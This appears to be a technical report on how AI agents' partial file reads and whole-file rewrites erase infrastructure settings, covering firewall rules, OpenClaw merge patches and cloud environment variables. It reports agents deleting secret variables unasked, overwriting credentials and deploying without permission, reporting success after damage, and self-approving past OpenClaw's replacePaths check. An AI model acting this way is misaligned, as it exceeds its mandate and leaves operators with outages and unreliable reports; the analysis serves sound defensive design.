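# Partial file reading and destructive overwrites by AI agents editing infrastructure configuration

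## How an AI agent reads, changes and applies a configuration file

Organisations run their servers, networks and databases from configuration files, which are text files that set out which programs should run, which machines may connect to each other and who may log in. AI agents now edit many of these files. An agent may read only part of a file and write that part back as if it were the whole, a mistake that would be unusual for a person using a text editor. A deployment tool can then remove from the running system everything the new file leaves out.

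Whether an agent's edit causes damage depends on what the agent sees, what it writes, and what the receiving system does with the result. An incomplete view of the file causes harm only if it leads the agent to write a faulty change and the system then applies that change.

### What the agent sees

An agent is a language model plus a harness, the program around the model that carries out its requests. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, uses this formula. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, such as a request to read a file or run a command, the harness carries it out and returns the result.

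*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a final message to the user. After a tool call, the harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, such as a note that it has added the file the user wanted.

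The model works only from its prompt and has no continuous view of the disk. The prompt must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that a model can handle in one call, input and output together. Bolin points out that a single request can trigger hundreds of tool calls, which can fill the window. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the history with a shorter version. Seven of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined have a model summarise the history once it passes a set length. A file that the agent earlier read in full may then be reduced to a sentence or two. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, records whether the context holds each file in full, in part, as a summary or not at all.

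Tools also shorten what they return. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends letting tools return pages, ranges or filtered results, or cut long output at a default limit. Otherwise an agent can waste its limited attention on irrelevant text, like someone reading an address book from the front to find one contact. Anthropic's *Context Engineering for AI Agents* gives another reason, which it calls "context rot". A model recalls information from its context less accurately as the context grows, well before the window is full.

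A default limit of 2,000 lines per read is fairly common. OpenDev, an open-source agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), has this limit, as does the harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026). OpenDev also shortens any text longer than 30,000 characters by keeping only the first and last 10,000. This suits program code, where the imports are at the top and recent additions are often at the bottom, but it works much less well for a long list of settings, where the middle matters as much as the ends.

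All of these are partial reads, in which the agent gets only part of the content because the harness truncated it, limited it to a range, summarised it or masked some values. Most partial reads are harmless; for example, an agent fixing one function doesn't need to see all the others.

### What the agent writes

A harness can offer two ways to change an existing file. In a whole-file rewrite, the model produces the complete new text and the harness replaces the old text with it, so any existing line the model doesn't reproduce is lost. In a targeted edit, the model supplies a piece of existing text and its replacement, and the harness finds that piece and swaps it. The rest of the file stays unchanged, even if the model has never read it.

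Harness builders have mostly settled on targeted edits. Of the eleven systems in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, ten edit code, and all ten can change a chosen piece of text, though several also have a whole-file tool. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, switches to its whole-file tool after three failed edits. OpenDev's write tool can create new files but not overwrite existing ones because, according to Bui, agents that reconstruct a file from memory commonly overwrite it by accident. To reduce cost, *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends patching small changes in place and keeping full rewrites for new files or changes that span the file.

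Targeted edits can also fail. The search text has to match the file, and *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes the method as brittle to differences in whitespace, while a rewrite copes better with complex restructuring but becomes expensive and error-prone in long files. The search text also has to match in only one place. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested search-and-replace edits derived from the known correct answers, and 11 of 97 came out wrong. In all 11, the search text occurred more than once and the program changed the first occurrence. This is a real risk in configuration files, which contain many near-identical lines. Many harnesses therefore return an error unless the match is unique.

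Targeted edits don't clearly produce better code, either. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) found that the two methods performed about equally well and used about the same number of tokens, partly because search-and-replace has to quote the old text as well as the new. The choice may therefore matter little for a short file that the agent can see in full. The argument for targeted edits is strongest when the agent can't see part of the file.

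### What the receiving system does

Declarative configuration describes the desired end state of a system, whereas other configuration lists commands to run in order. A tool compares the declarative description with what exists and changes the system to match. People like this approach because the file also serves as a record of the system. To remove a firewall rule, an engineer deletes its line and applies the file.

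Under the same arrangement, the tool can treat a missing entry as an instruction to delete, and it cannot distinguish a line that someone removed on purpose from one that was accidentally left out of a copy.

An incomplete update does more damage if the tool replaces the existing configuration than if it merges the update into it, because replacing discards whatever the update omits. The Linux program `iptables-restore`, which loads firewall rules from a file, replaces by default. According to its manual page, *iptables-restore(8)*, it deletes all previous contents of a table before loading the new ones, unless the operator adds the `--noflush` option.

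The `kubectl apply` command in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, removes some of the settings that a new file omits and keeps others. It compares the new file, the live settings, and a stored copy of the file from the previous run. It clears a field from the live system if the field is in the stored copy but not in the new file, and leaves alone any field that exists only in the live system. In the documentation's example, an engineer sets the number of running copies of a program to 2 with a separate command, then applies a new file that omits both that number and a waiting time that the earlier file contained. The command keeps the number and removes the waiting time.

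Merging gives less protection than the word suggests, because `kubectl apply` handles a setting that an agent's rewrite dropped the same way as one that someone chose to remove.

The command is safer with whole objects, such as an entire program with all its settings. It deletes an object whose file is missing only if the operator adds the `--prune` option, and the Kubernetes documentation recommends deleting objects by name instead. The documentation also warns against pruning from a subdirectory, because the command can then delete objects whose files are elsewhere. People can make this mistake too, since it requires only a partial view of the files and a tool that treats absence as deletion. Terraform, which creates cloud servers and databases from such descriptions, also plans to destroy a resource whose entry is removed.

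### A worked example: 2,600 firewall rules

A hypothetical company keeps its firewall rules in a 2,600-line file, one rule per line. A deployment script adds the opening and closing lines that `iptables-restore` requires and loads the result on a server. The firewall drops any connection that no rule allows. An engineer asks an agent to let a monitoring machine at 10.0.8.15 reach port 9100.

The agent opens the file, and the read tool stops at line 2,000. Around line 1,200 the agent finds rules for other monitoring machines. It then writes the whole file out again, with this as the new line 1,201:

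`-A INPUT -p tcp -s 10.0.8.15 --dport 9100 -j ACCEPT`

The file now has 2,001 lines instead of 2,601. The old lines 2,001 to 2,600 are gone, including, in this example, the rules that allow the payment provider's connections and the engineers' remote logins.

The deployment script first checks the syntax with `iptables-restore --test`, which parses the rules and builds the rule set without applying it. All 2,001 lines are valid, so the file passes. The check doesn't compare the file with the rules already running, so it doesn't detect that rules are missing. A required closing line in the file would help only a little. A copy cut off at line 2,000 would fail because it lacked that line, but a model that rewrites the file will normally include it.

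When the script applies the file, the program deletes the 2,600 rules in the running table and loads 2,001. New connections from the payment provider then fail. Firewalls commonly have an early rule that admits traffic on connections already open, so existing sessions may continue for a while, delaying the first complaints. If the firewall instead admitted everything that no rule blocks, the result could be worse, because losing 600 blocking rules would expose the server without prompting any complaints.

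Merging would have only partly protected the company. With `--noflush`, the old rules would have stayed in force and the program would have added the 2,001 lines after them, for a total of 4,601 rules, including 2,000 duplicates. But a rule that an engineer deliberately deletes from the file would also stay in force, which is why replacing is the default. The file would also still be missing 600 rules, so a server that the company rebuilt from it a month later would start without them.

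The agent can also do the same task with a targeted edit. It searches the file for `9100`, reads twenty lines around the result, and submits the rule on line 1,200 as the text to find. The replacement text is that same rule followed by the new one. The harness confirms that the text to find occurs once, replaces it and saves the file.

| | Whole-file rewrite | Targeted edit |
|---|---|---|
| Lines before | 2,600 | 2,600 |
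| Lines the model typed | 2,001 | 3 |
| Lines after | 2,001 | 2,601 |
| Old rules lost | 600 | 0 |
| Syntax check | passes | passes |

A targeted edit preserves the last 600 rules, but the agent still has not read them, and they may conflict with the new rule. The firewall acts on the first rule that accepts or drops a packet. If line 2,400 blocks 10.0.8.15 because somebody found that machine compromised, the new rule at line 1,201 overrides the block.

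### Why nobody notices

The agent sees no sign of failure during the rewrite. OpenDev's write tool, for example, returns the file's path and the number of bytes saved, which confirms only that the text was saved. The agent has no reason to look for 600 lines that never entered its context window. If it reopens the file to check its work, the 2,000-line limit cuts off only the last line, and the result looks like the file it read earlier with one rule added. It then correctly reports that it has added the rule. In reports of real incidents where an agent damaged files and its reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

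A read tool can mark where it cut the text, so that the agent can tell right away that it has only part of the file. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) examined what agents do after seeing such a marker, using 600 published runs of coding agents on two openly available models. Markers appeared in 518 of 56,164 tool results, under 1%, but 367 of the 600 runs contained at least one. When the marker came with advice, such as to narrow the search, the agent's next action was a narrower query 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% after a bare marker. There were only 50 bare markers, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The traces also don't show whether the agents ever recovered the right content. Still, more than half the time, agents did not follow a bare marker with a narrower query, which makes it risky to let them rewrite a whole file after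 a truncated read.

If the agent only saves the file, the firewall keeps running its 2,600 old rules until the next deployment, which may come a week later and include a colleague's unrelated change. This delay makes the problem worse, because the colleague sees an outage right after their own change and looks there first. The diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new files, was available all along and would have shown one line added and 600 removed, but the agent's positive one-line summary gave people little reason to check it.

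### Lost updates, blast radius and the kinds of failure

A complete read can also go out of date. Suppose the agent reads all 2,600 lines at 10:00, a colleague adds a rule at 10:05, and the agent writes its version of the whole file at 10:10. Because the agent worked from an older copy, it erases the colleague's rule, an error called a lost update. As Bui explains, OpenDev guards against this by recording the time of each read and refusing an edit if the file has changed since, with a tolerance of 50 milliseconds. Changes to the running system can also be lost. If an engineer adds an emergency rule directly on the server and never enters it in the file, the next replacement of the running rules will erase it, however carefully the agent edited the file.

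The harm from any of these errors depends on the change's blast radius, meaning the systems, data and users it could harm if it is wrong. The number of edited lines is a poor measure of blast radius. The same 600 missing rules do far more damage if the company loads the file on forty servers than on one, and a single line that changes the firewall's default could cut off everybody. A better estimate starts with comparing the new configuration to the running one before the change takes effect. In Kubernetes, the `kubectl diff` command prints this comparison.

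Three kinds of failure are easy to confuse in accounts of real incidents, but they need different remedies. In one kind, which includes the firewall rewrite, the agent loses content because it read only part of the file. A harness could have prevented that loss by blocking the agent from overwriting a file it had not read to the end.

That check would not prevent losses when an agent rewrites a file it could see in full, because models make copying errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a model copies each line correctly with probability 0.9999 and that errors are independent. The chance of copying all 2,600 lines correctly is 0.9999^2600, or about 0.77, so nearly one rewrite in four would damage at least one line. Text can also be lost while it is being written to disk. *Resilient Write* (2026) lists large payloads that transport limits or buffers cut short without warning, and files that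 a crash leaves half written. Targeted edits help because the model has much less to copy.

An agent can also cause an outage because it is wrong about its environment. For example, it might read every rule and edit the file correctly, but then load it on a live server that it mistakes for a test machine. Limiting what the agent can access or requiring a person to approve the command might have prevented this outage, but a full read or a smaller edit would not have.

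## OpenClaw: stopping shortened listings from erasing settings

The firewall program in the worked example replaces a whole table at once. Some systems merge parts of an update into the existing settings and use other parts to replace them, so an agent can safely omit one setting but delete half of a list in the same update. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord, works this way. Its developers have added a check aimed at partial reads.

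A background program called the Gateway connects OpenClaw's model to the chat apps. Its settings are in one file, `openclaw.json`, which specifies who may message the agent, which tools it may use, and the tokens (passwords for programs) that log it in to each chat service. For a time, the agent could change these settings itself, for example by editing its access list when an owner asked it to accept messages from a new person.

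OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* documents calls for reading and changing the configuration. `config.get` returns the current settings and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the configuration. `config.patch` changes part of the configuration, and `config.apply` replaces all of it.

### How a merge patch treats lists

`config.patch` uses JSON merge patch, a standard format for describing changes to JSON data. A JSON object holds named values, such as `{"port": 18789}`, and an array is a list, such as `["Ana", "Ben"]`. A patch is an object that contains only the settings the sender wants to change. If a new value is `null`, the receiving program deletes the setting. If it is an object, the program applies the same rules to the settings inside it. Any other value, including an array, replaces the old one entirely.

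| Existing settings | Patch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `{"a": 1, "b": 2}` | `{"b": 3}` | `{"a": 1, "b": 3}` |
| `{"a": 1, "b": 2}` | `{"b": null}` | `{"a": 1}` |
| `{"list": [1, 2, 3]}` | `{"list": [4]}` | `{"list": [4]}` |

A merge patch works like a targeted edit on objects, because anything the sender leaves out stays as it was. But array entries have no names that a program could use to match old entries to new ones. A patch containing a single phone number could mean "add this number" or "make this the only number", and the standard specifies the second meaning. To make even the smallest change to a list, such as adding one number, the sender has to supply the complete new list, just as rewriting a file requires supplying all of its contents.

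### Twelve phone numbers, five of them visible

Suppose a small company lets OpenClaw answer its staff on WhatsApp and uses the `allowlist` policy. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the agent then answers only senders in a list called `allowFrom` and people who have paired with it separately. The list has 12 phone numbers, and a manager asks the agent to add a new colleague.

The agent calls `config.get`. The configuration is long, and the harness cuts the output after the fifth number. The agent adds the colleague's number to the five it can see and sends this patch:

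```
{ channels: { whatsapp: { allowFrom: [
    "+15555550101", "+15555550102", "+15555550103",
    "+15555550104", "+15555550105", "+15555550113"
] } } }
```

Under plain merge-patch rules, the list now has 6 numbers instead of 13, and seven people have lost access. The rest of the WhatsApp settings survive because the patch doesn't mention them. No error appears. The Gateway checks settings strictly, and OpenClaw's documentation says it won't start if the file contains an unknown name or a value of the wrong type, but a list of six phone numbers passes those checks just as a list of twelve does.

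The new colleague can write to the agent straight away, so the manager can reasonably think the job is done. The agent ignores the other seven, as it does strangers.

Losing entries from a list of prohibitions could be worse, as with the firewall's blocking rules. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* includes a sample profile for an agent that talks to the public, with 12 forbidden tools in alphabetical order. If an agent saw only the first five and wrote those back, the list would lose `exec`, which runs commands on the machine, along with `read`, `write` and four others. The sample's separate list of permitted tools would still block them, but an owner who relied on the prohibitions alone would have let a publicly reachable agent run commands.

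### Why the hash matches

OpenClaw had a safeguard against a different error, overwriting a configuration that had changed since it was read. Once a configuration file exists, both `config.patch` and `config.apply` require `baseHash`, the hash that `config.get` returned. The Gateway rejects the write if `baseHash` differs from the hash of the current configuration.

This prevents lost updates, because a colleague's change alters the hash and the agent then has to read the settings again. The notes for OpenClaw version 2026.5.12-beta.5 list a later improvement to its own commands, which lets those running at the same time reapply safe changes on top of the newer settings instead of overwriting them.

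In the WhatsApp example, however, nobody else has changed anything. The Gateway computed the hash from the full configuration, with all 12 numbers, and the agent received that hash intact along with a shortened list. The hash therefore matches when the agent sends it back. A match shows that the configuration hasn't changed since the agent requested it, but not how much of it the agent saw. If the harness cut the text after the Gateway sent it, the Gateway cannot detect the cut. Checks that a file on disk hasn't changed since the agent read it have the same limit.

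Comparing values would work better here. OpenClaw's command-line reference, *Config*, describes an option, `--expect-current-json`, that lets the caller state the value it believes a setting has now. If an agent passed its five numbers, the command would fail without saving anything, because the real list has twelve. The developers offer this option for scripts that should change a setting only if it still has the value they last observed, but it would catch a partial read equally well. It is optional, though, and works for only one setting at a time.

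### Naming the list that may shrink

The Gateway has the full configuration when it writes a patch, so it can check what the patch would remove, even though it can't detect what the agent saw. If a `config.patch` call would remove entries from an existing array, or delete the array, the Gateway now rejects it unless the sender has named that array in an extra field called `replacePaths`. According to the documentation, this stops "truncated config.get snapshots from silently clobbering routing or allowlist arrays".

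In the example, the Gateway receives 6 numbers, compares them with the 12 it has, and finds that 7 are missing. The agent hasn't named `channels.whatsapp.allowFrom` in `replacePaths`, so the Gateway rejects the patch and all 12 people keep their access. The agent can then read just that list, which is short enough to arrive whole, and send 13 numbers. This patch removes nothing, so the agent doesn't need to name the list in `replacePaths`.

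The path has to be exact. Naming the parent, `channels.whatsapp`, doesn't authorise a change to the arrays inside it, and neither does a wildcard. To delete a whole object, the sender has to name every array it contains, even the empty ones. This is tedious, but it makes careless deletion harder, because an agent that saw only the beginning of a section can't name the arrays further down unless it goes back to look or learns their names another way.

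After a refusal, an agent can get past the check by sending the same six numbers again with the path added. This lets the model that saw only part of the list approve its own change, and the Gateway doesn't test whether it has since read the rest. How often agents do this probably depends on the wording of the error. In Kumar's traces, agents narrowed their search more often when a truncation marker came with advice, which suggests that an error telling the agent to read the full list first would help.

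The other weakness appears when the agent should remove something. Say one of the 12 people leaves the company, and that person's number is among the five the agent can see. The agent sends the remaining four and correctly names the list in `replacePaths`, because it means to shorten the list. Naming the list permits the removal of any number of entries, so the Gateway accepts the patch, and the list falls from 12 numbers to 4 instead of 11.

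A format that names individual entries would avoid this. In Docker's similar patch format for agent settings, a plus sign after a list's name appends entries, and a minus sign removes matching ones. With such a format, an agent could add the new colleague or remove the one who left without repeating anyone else's number.

### Partial updates that deleted agents

OpenClaw had an earlier and more severe case of the array problem. One installation can run several agents, each with its own working folder and model, and the configuration kept them in an array called `agents.list`. Under plain merge-patch rules, a patch that listed only the agent whose model it changed would delete all the others.

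The developers first dealt with this by matching entries on their `id` field. If the patch contained an entry with the id `main`, the Gateway merged it into the existing `main` and left the rest of the list unchanged. OpenClaw's *chore (changelog): document config.patch agents.list merge hardening* lists this change, number 6766, and explains that partial updates should no longer silently delete unrelated agents.

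The new method merged entries by id only if every entry in both the existing list and the patch had one. If even one entry in the patch lacked an id, the code replaced the whole array, as before. An agent that updated `main` correctly but forgot the id on a second entry could still wipe out everything it hadn't mentioned. This is a bad default, because a malformed patch is a sign that the sender may not know what it is doing.

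*fix(config): prevent config.patch from destroying arrays when patch entries lack id*, by stakeswky and sebslight, removed this behaviour after report 17989. The code now requires ids only in the existing list. It merges patch entries that have ids and appends any that don't. An agent entry with no id is invalid, so the Gateway's later check rejects the entire patch. One of the new tests sends such a patch and checks that the configuration's hash is unchanged. The sender also loses the valid part of its change, but it gets an error and no agents disappear.

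Another test starts with four agents called `main`, `ota`, `trading` and `codex`, changes the model of `main`, and checks that all four remain. The patch's only entry has an id, so the test would have passed under the older code too. It would catch a return of the original fault, while the tests with a missing id cover the new one. The changelog entries don't give the number of affected users, so it is hard to know how common these deletions were.

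Neither change helped lists whose entries have no ids. Phone numbers are plain text with no id field, so the code still replaced the whole list of them. `replacePaths` addresses this gap.

OpenClaw has since moved its agents from the array to an object, `agents.entries`, in which each agent's id is the name of its entry. This is cleaner because objects merge by default, so an agent missing from a patch stays in place without any code to match entries. To delete an agent, the sender has to set it to `null`. The same approach could work for phone numbers, though it would make the file clumsier.

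Ordinary programs can cause similar losses without an AI model. OpenClaw's *fix(cli): use raw config instead of runtime-merged config in config set/unset* changed two commands to start from the settings as the owner wrote them rather than from a copy the running program had combined with its defaults. Its test checks that existing settings survive when someone sets a new value.

### A placeholder in place of working tokens

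A merge patch can also do damage by including too much. *Telegram 404 Disaster*, by linou518, describes first-hand a patch that disconnected every Telegram bot in an installation. The post is the log of an AI agent called Joe, and TechsFree, which published it, credits it to its "AI team", so the explanation of the causes deserves some caution. The mechanism described fits the merge-patch rules, however.

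The agent tried to change one bot's display name through `config.patch`. It had recently adopted a rule to make all changes that way, after an earlier mishap with direct editing. It built the patch from a template and left in a line that set `botToken` to `placeholder-kept`. The text was apparently meant to keep the existing token, but a merge patch keeps a value only if the patch leaves out its name. The Gateway stored `placeholder-kept` as the token, and when the bots tried to log in with it, Telegram returned a 404 error to each of them.

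A person then restored the tokens from a backup and checked the bots one by one, which took about 30 minutes. It isn't clear why renaming one bot affected all of them. A merge patch changes only the settings it includes, so the template probably listed every account, each with the same placeholder.

The hash check wouldn't have prevented this because the agent had a current copy of the settings, and `replacePaths` wouldn't have because a token is text, not an array. The placeholder was also valid as text, and OpenClaw documents that saving a setting doesn't test whether a key works.

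Masking makes such mistakes more likely. `config.get` rightly hides tokens from the model, so an agent that rebuilds a section from what it has read can't include the real ones. The Gateway restores hidden secrets before it saves a patch, but presumably it recognises only its own mask, not a phrase from a template. Cloud services that mask values carry the same risk.

After the incident, linou518 banned tokens from patches and began testing changes on one machine before the others. OpenClaw has also made it easier to recover from a wrong token. If an owner pastes a new key into the setup chat, OpenClaw saves it in a separate store and puts only a reference in the configuration. It never overwrites an entry in that store, so the previous key remains available if the new one is wrong.

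### Limits on what an agent may change

These checks concern how an agent changes a setting. In the spring of 2026, the developers also restricted which settings it could change, mainly for security. A model that reads messages from strangers may follow instructions hidden in them, and could then rewrite the rules meant to restrict it.

OpenClaw had kept a list of settings that agents were not allowed to change, but the developers maintained it by hand, and it fell behind as the product gained new settings. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) rates the resulting vulnerability as high severity. Version 2026.4.23 instead let agents change only a short list of settings, mostly concerning prompts, models and whether the agent waits for someone to mention it in a group chat. The Gateway tool refused changes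 to any other setting through either `config.patch` or `config.apply`.

This also limits the damage a partial read can do. A list of permitted senders isn't among the settings the advisory describes as open to agents, so the tool would have refused the WhatsApp patch no matter how many numbers it contained. But a prompt is a single piece of text, and often a long one. An agent that read only the first half and saved an edited version would delete the second half, and `replacePaths` wouldn't apply because no array had shrunk.

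In the current design, according to OpenClaw, the agent's own tool can read the configuration but cannot write it. To make a change, the agent sends a request to a separate setup agent, which turns it into one of a fixed set of operations, such as setting one value or creating an agent. In restricted sessions, a person must approve the exact operation within 10 minutes. In sessions with full access, which can be the default, OpenClaw applies permitted changes without asking, although its documentation describes a setting that requires approval there too.

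Approval helps only if the person can see what will be deleted. A request to set the list to six numbers looks reasonable to somebody who doesn't remember that it had twelve. A third-party add-on described in *Plugin API* handles this well by applying the agent's patch to a copy of the full file on disk, summarising the differences, and posting the request to Discord with buttons to approve or deny it. The comparison can therefore include entries that the agent never saw.

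### Replacing everything, and editing the file directly

`config.apply` remains the most dangerous call. It replaces the whole configuration, so it has no equivalent of `replacePaths`, and the documentation directs people to it for full replacements. If an agent or script read a shortened configuration and sent it back through `config.apply`, the hash would match, as in the WhatsApp example, and the call could erase entire sections instead of seven phone numbers.

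Validation offers little protection, because a very short configuration can be valid. An older version of OpenClaw's documentation shows how easy the mistake is, even though it came with a warning and advice to keep a backup. Its sample `config.apply` call sends a configuration with one setting, the agent's working folder, and asks for a wake-up message in a WhatsApp conversation afterwards. Running it on a working installation would erase every other setting, including those for WhatsApp.

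As a last check, OpenClaw's programs refuse to save a configuration that looks like a destructive overwrite, and they put the rejected version in a separate file for inspection. The command-line reference doesn't define what counts as destructive. The check seems likely to catch a nearly empty file, but it may well miss a file that lacks one list, or half of one.

Agents no longer have `config.apply` in their own tool, but many can run shell commands, including an OpenClaw command that can make any Gateway call. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* lists four modes, which determine whether a person sees such a command before it runs. The strictest denies commands, the next sends those outside an approved list to a person, the third has a language model review them, and the most permissive has no reviewer.

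An agent with file access can also open `openclaw.json` and edit it like any other text file. OpenClaw permits this for repairs when the normal commands don't work, with instructions to inspect the actual file, keep a copy, make a narrow change and read the result back. Those instructions help only if the agent follows them. The Gateway checks an edited file only for validity, so a shortened allowlist would pass.

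Recovering the seven missing phone numbers would then require a backup of the file. OpenClaw's change history would record that `channels.whatsapp.allowFrom` had changed, but it stores only the names of settings, not their values, to protect secrets.

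## Environment variables: hidden values and updates that replace the whole set

OpenClaw hides tokens from the model and restores them when it saves a change. Cloud hosting services hide secrets too, but an agent can still delete or overwrite values it isn't allowed to see. Environment variables, where many teams keep the passwords their programs need, are the settings most at risk.

An environment variable is a name paired with a piece of text, such as `LOG_LEVEL=INFO`, that a hosting service passes to a program. The main advantage of these variables is that an operator can change what a program does without changing its code, according to *Working with Lambda environment variables*, the AWS guide for Amazon's service that runs small programs called functions. For example, the same code can use a test database in one place and the customers' database in another, with only the variable that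 holds the database address changed. AWS advises against keeping passwords and keys in environment variables and offers a separate store for them, but many teams keep them in variables anyway.

A single missing variable can stop a service. Heroku, another hosting company, had an outage in 2020 after an engineer deployed new code to machines that hadn't yet received a variable the code needed to log in to an internal service. The internal service rejected the calls, and users saw errors. A missing variable can also cause damage without producing an error if the program falls back on a default. For instance, a shop that defaults to its payment company's test mode would keep taking orders without collecting any money.

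### Eighteen "empty" variables on Netlify

A developer's first-hand account, *The First Real Problem* (2026), describes an agent called Jarvis that deleted working secrets. On 21 February 2026 the developer asked it why the site publicapis.io no longer built on Netlify, a web hosting service. The error message gave the program's size as the cause, but the agent worked out that the problem was the environment variables, which totalled about 4,200 bytes against a limit of 4,096. It packed twelve of the 34 variables into two, in a format the code already supported, and the build succeeded.

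Half an hour later the agent reported that it had also deleted 18 variables that looked empty, "to reduce clutter", though nobody had asked it to. Three of them held an access token for the payment processor, a secret for checking that payment notifications were genuine, and the secret that signed users' login tokens. Netlify's interface had returned all three as empty strings because they were secret.

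For about an hour, users couldn't subscribe or manage their accounts. The developer lost no money, because the transactions waited in a queue. But Netlify couldn't restore the deleted values and the agent had never seen them, so the developer had to issue new ones and enter them by hand.

The numbers in the developer's account don't quite add up. Replacing 12 of 34 variables with 2 leaves 24, not the 21 reported, and the account doesn't identify the other 15 deletions. Netlify's *Secrets Controller* does support the central point. Once someone marks a value as secret, nobody can read it back, and code outside Netlify's own systems gets only a masked version. The claim that the mask is an empty string rests on the developer's account.

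Afterwards the agent saved a note to ask before deleting Netlify variables that look empty, and a broader rule to ask before running destructive commands. The broader rule covers more services, but it relies on the model recognising that a command is destructive, and deleting a variable that looks empty doesn't seem destructive.

### Masking as a partial read

In the Netlify deletion, the agent had a complete list of the variables' names, but their values were masked, so it had still done only a partial read. When the harness cuts a listing short, whole entries are missing, and an agent may notice that the list stops abruptly. A masked listing includes every entry, so nothing appears to be missing. A rule that an agent must read something before changing it would have allowed the deletion, because the agent had read everything the interface would give it.

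An empty string is a particularly poor mask because a variable with no value looks the same. People can misread such masks too. A user of the hosting service Qovery, markvantage, reported as a bug that the command-line tool returned `null` for every secret, and staff replied that this was intended.

In *Incident Report*, murphycrews describes another case. The user asked the support agent of Railway, a hosting service, about a program that kept failing at startup. The program already had a storage bucket (a place for files) and the credentials for it. The agent could apparently see that the variables were set but couldn't read their values, and it concluded that the bucket was missing. It created a new, empty bucket, overwrote the credentials with references to it, and deployed the result without asking. It then asked the user for the original credentials because it couldn't access the variables'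 history. This is one user's account, and the user inferred the agent's reasoning from what it did.

Letting agents see every value would avoid these mistakes but create a security problem. Lambda shows variables in readable form, and Datadog Security Labs' *Secrets exposed in Lambda function environment variables* points out that anyone with certain very common read permissions can see them. Agent products are starting to hide more values, so agents will probably have to keep managing settings they can't read. In Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, for example, the agent's working environment holds only a placeholder for each key, and the model never sees the real one.

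### Commands that replace and commands that merge

On Netlify the agent had to issue delete commands, but on some other services it can delete a variable just by leaving it out of an update.

Lambda's UpdateFunctionConfiguration call leaves a function's environment variables unchanged if the request omits them, as when an operator changes only the memory. If the request includes any variables, AWS replaces the entire set, and its guide tells operators to resend every existing value when they add a new one. OpenClaw's merge patches treat lists the same way.

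Cloud Run, Google's service for running programs in containers, can replace the whole set of environment variables or update only some of them. Google Cloud's *Configure environment variables for services* describes `--set-env-vars` as "a destructive action" that deletes any variable missing from the new list. The `--update-env-vars` option adds or changes variables and keeps the rest. Two other options remove named variables or clear them all.

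A command's name doesn't reliably indicate whether it replaces the whole set of variables. At Square Cloud, a smaller host, `set` leaves other variables alone and a separate `replace` command swaps the whole set. At bunny.net, the call documented in *Set Container Environment Variables* removes every variable that the request omits. An agent that has learned what "set" means on one service can easily assume it means the same on another.

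| Service | Command or call | Variables the update omits |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Lambda | `update-function-configuration` with `--environment` | deleted |
| Google Cloud Run | `--set-env-vars` | deleted |
| Google Cloud Run | `--update-env-vars` | kept |
| Netlify | `env:import` | kept |
| Netlify | `env:import --replace-existing` | deleted |
| Square Cloud | `env set` | kept |
| Square Cloud | `env replace` | deleted |
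| bunny.net | Set Container Environment Variables | deleted |

### Nine variables, one update

Suppose a shop runs its checkout as a Lambda function with nine variables:

```
DATABASE_URL      PAYMENT_KEY       WEBHOOK_SECRET
SESSION_SECRET    MAIL_KEY          STORAGE_KEY
STORAGE_BUCKET    SHOP_URL          LOG_LEVEL
```

Some checkouts are slow, and an engineer asks an agent to turn on detailed logging. The agent runs this command:

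```
aws lambda update-function-configuration \
  --function-name checkout \
  --environment "Variables={LOG_LEVEL=DEBUG}"
```

AWS accepts the update, which leaves the function with one variable and deletes the other eight. The next customer's checkout fails because the program can't find its database, and the detailed log fills with an error unrelated to slow checkouts.

AWS publishes code samples in C++, Ruby and Swift that send the same update. They set `LOG_LEVEL` and no other variable, without first fetching the existing ones. This is harmless for a demonstration function with no other variables, but an agent could easily copy the pattern to a function that has some, where the update would delete them. The Swift sample reads the variables back afterward, but it only confirms that `LOG_LEVEL` is `DEBUG`, so it would report success even with the other eight missing.

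To make the change safely, the agent has to fetch all nine variables, change one and send all nine back. It is better to have ordinary code do this, so that the model doesn't have to retype the other eight values, several of them secret. boto3-helpers' *Source code for boto3_helpers.awslambda* has a function for this. According to its documentation, somebody else could change a variable between the fetch and the update. AWS lets the caller guard against overwriting such a change by sending back a revision number with the update. Like OpenClaw's hash, this wouldn't have prevented the loss of the other eight variables.

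If a service masks values and replaces the whole set with each update, an agent can't make a correct update from what it has read, because it has to either leave the secrets out or send the masks back. Astronomer, which hosts data-processing software, had a fault of this kind in its own web interface in December 2023, with no AI involved. According to Astronomer's *Modifying environment variables from the Astro UI may delete the values* (2023), the interface saves all variables together. The company was moving from an old internal system to a newly released one that handled blank and similar values differently, so editing any variable wiped the value of every secret variable. Astronomer asked customers to stop editing variables and resolved the problem about six hours later.

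### Missing variables without a known culprit

Nobody appears to have published a first-hand account of an agent losing variables by sending an incomplete set, but ordinary deployment software does lose them this way. In the forum thread *AWS Lambda environment variables cleared/removed on sls deploy*, a team found that each automatic deployment removed the Lambda variables that its configuration file didn't list.

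The closest match is *Environment variables not persisting on @medialink/dossier-service (Production)*, a post by wadagni-verite on Railway's forum. The user kept adding a database address to a live service, and it kept vanishing along with four other variables. Another user suggested that some script was sending an incomplete set with the option `replace: true`. A third tested the same call without that option, and nothing disappeared, because Railway merges by default. The suggested explanation is convincing, but nobody in the thread identified the script or its author.

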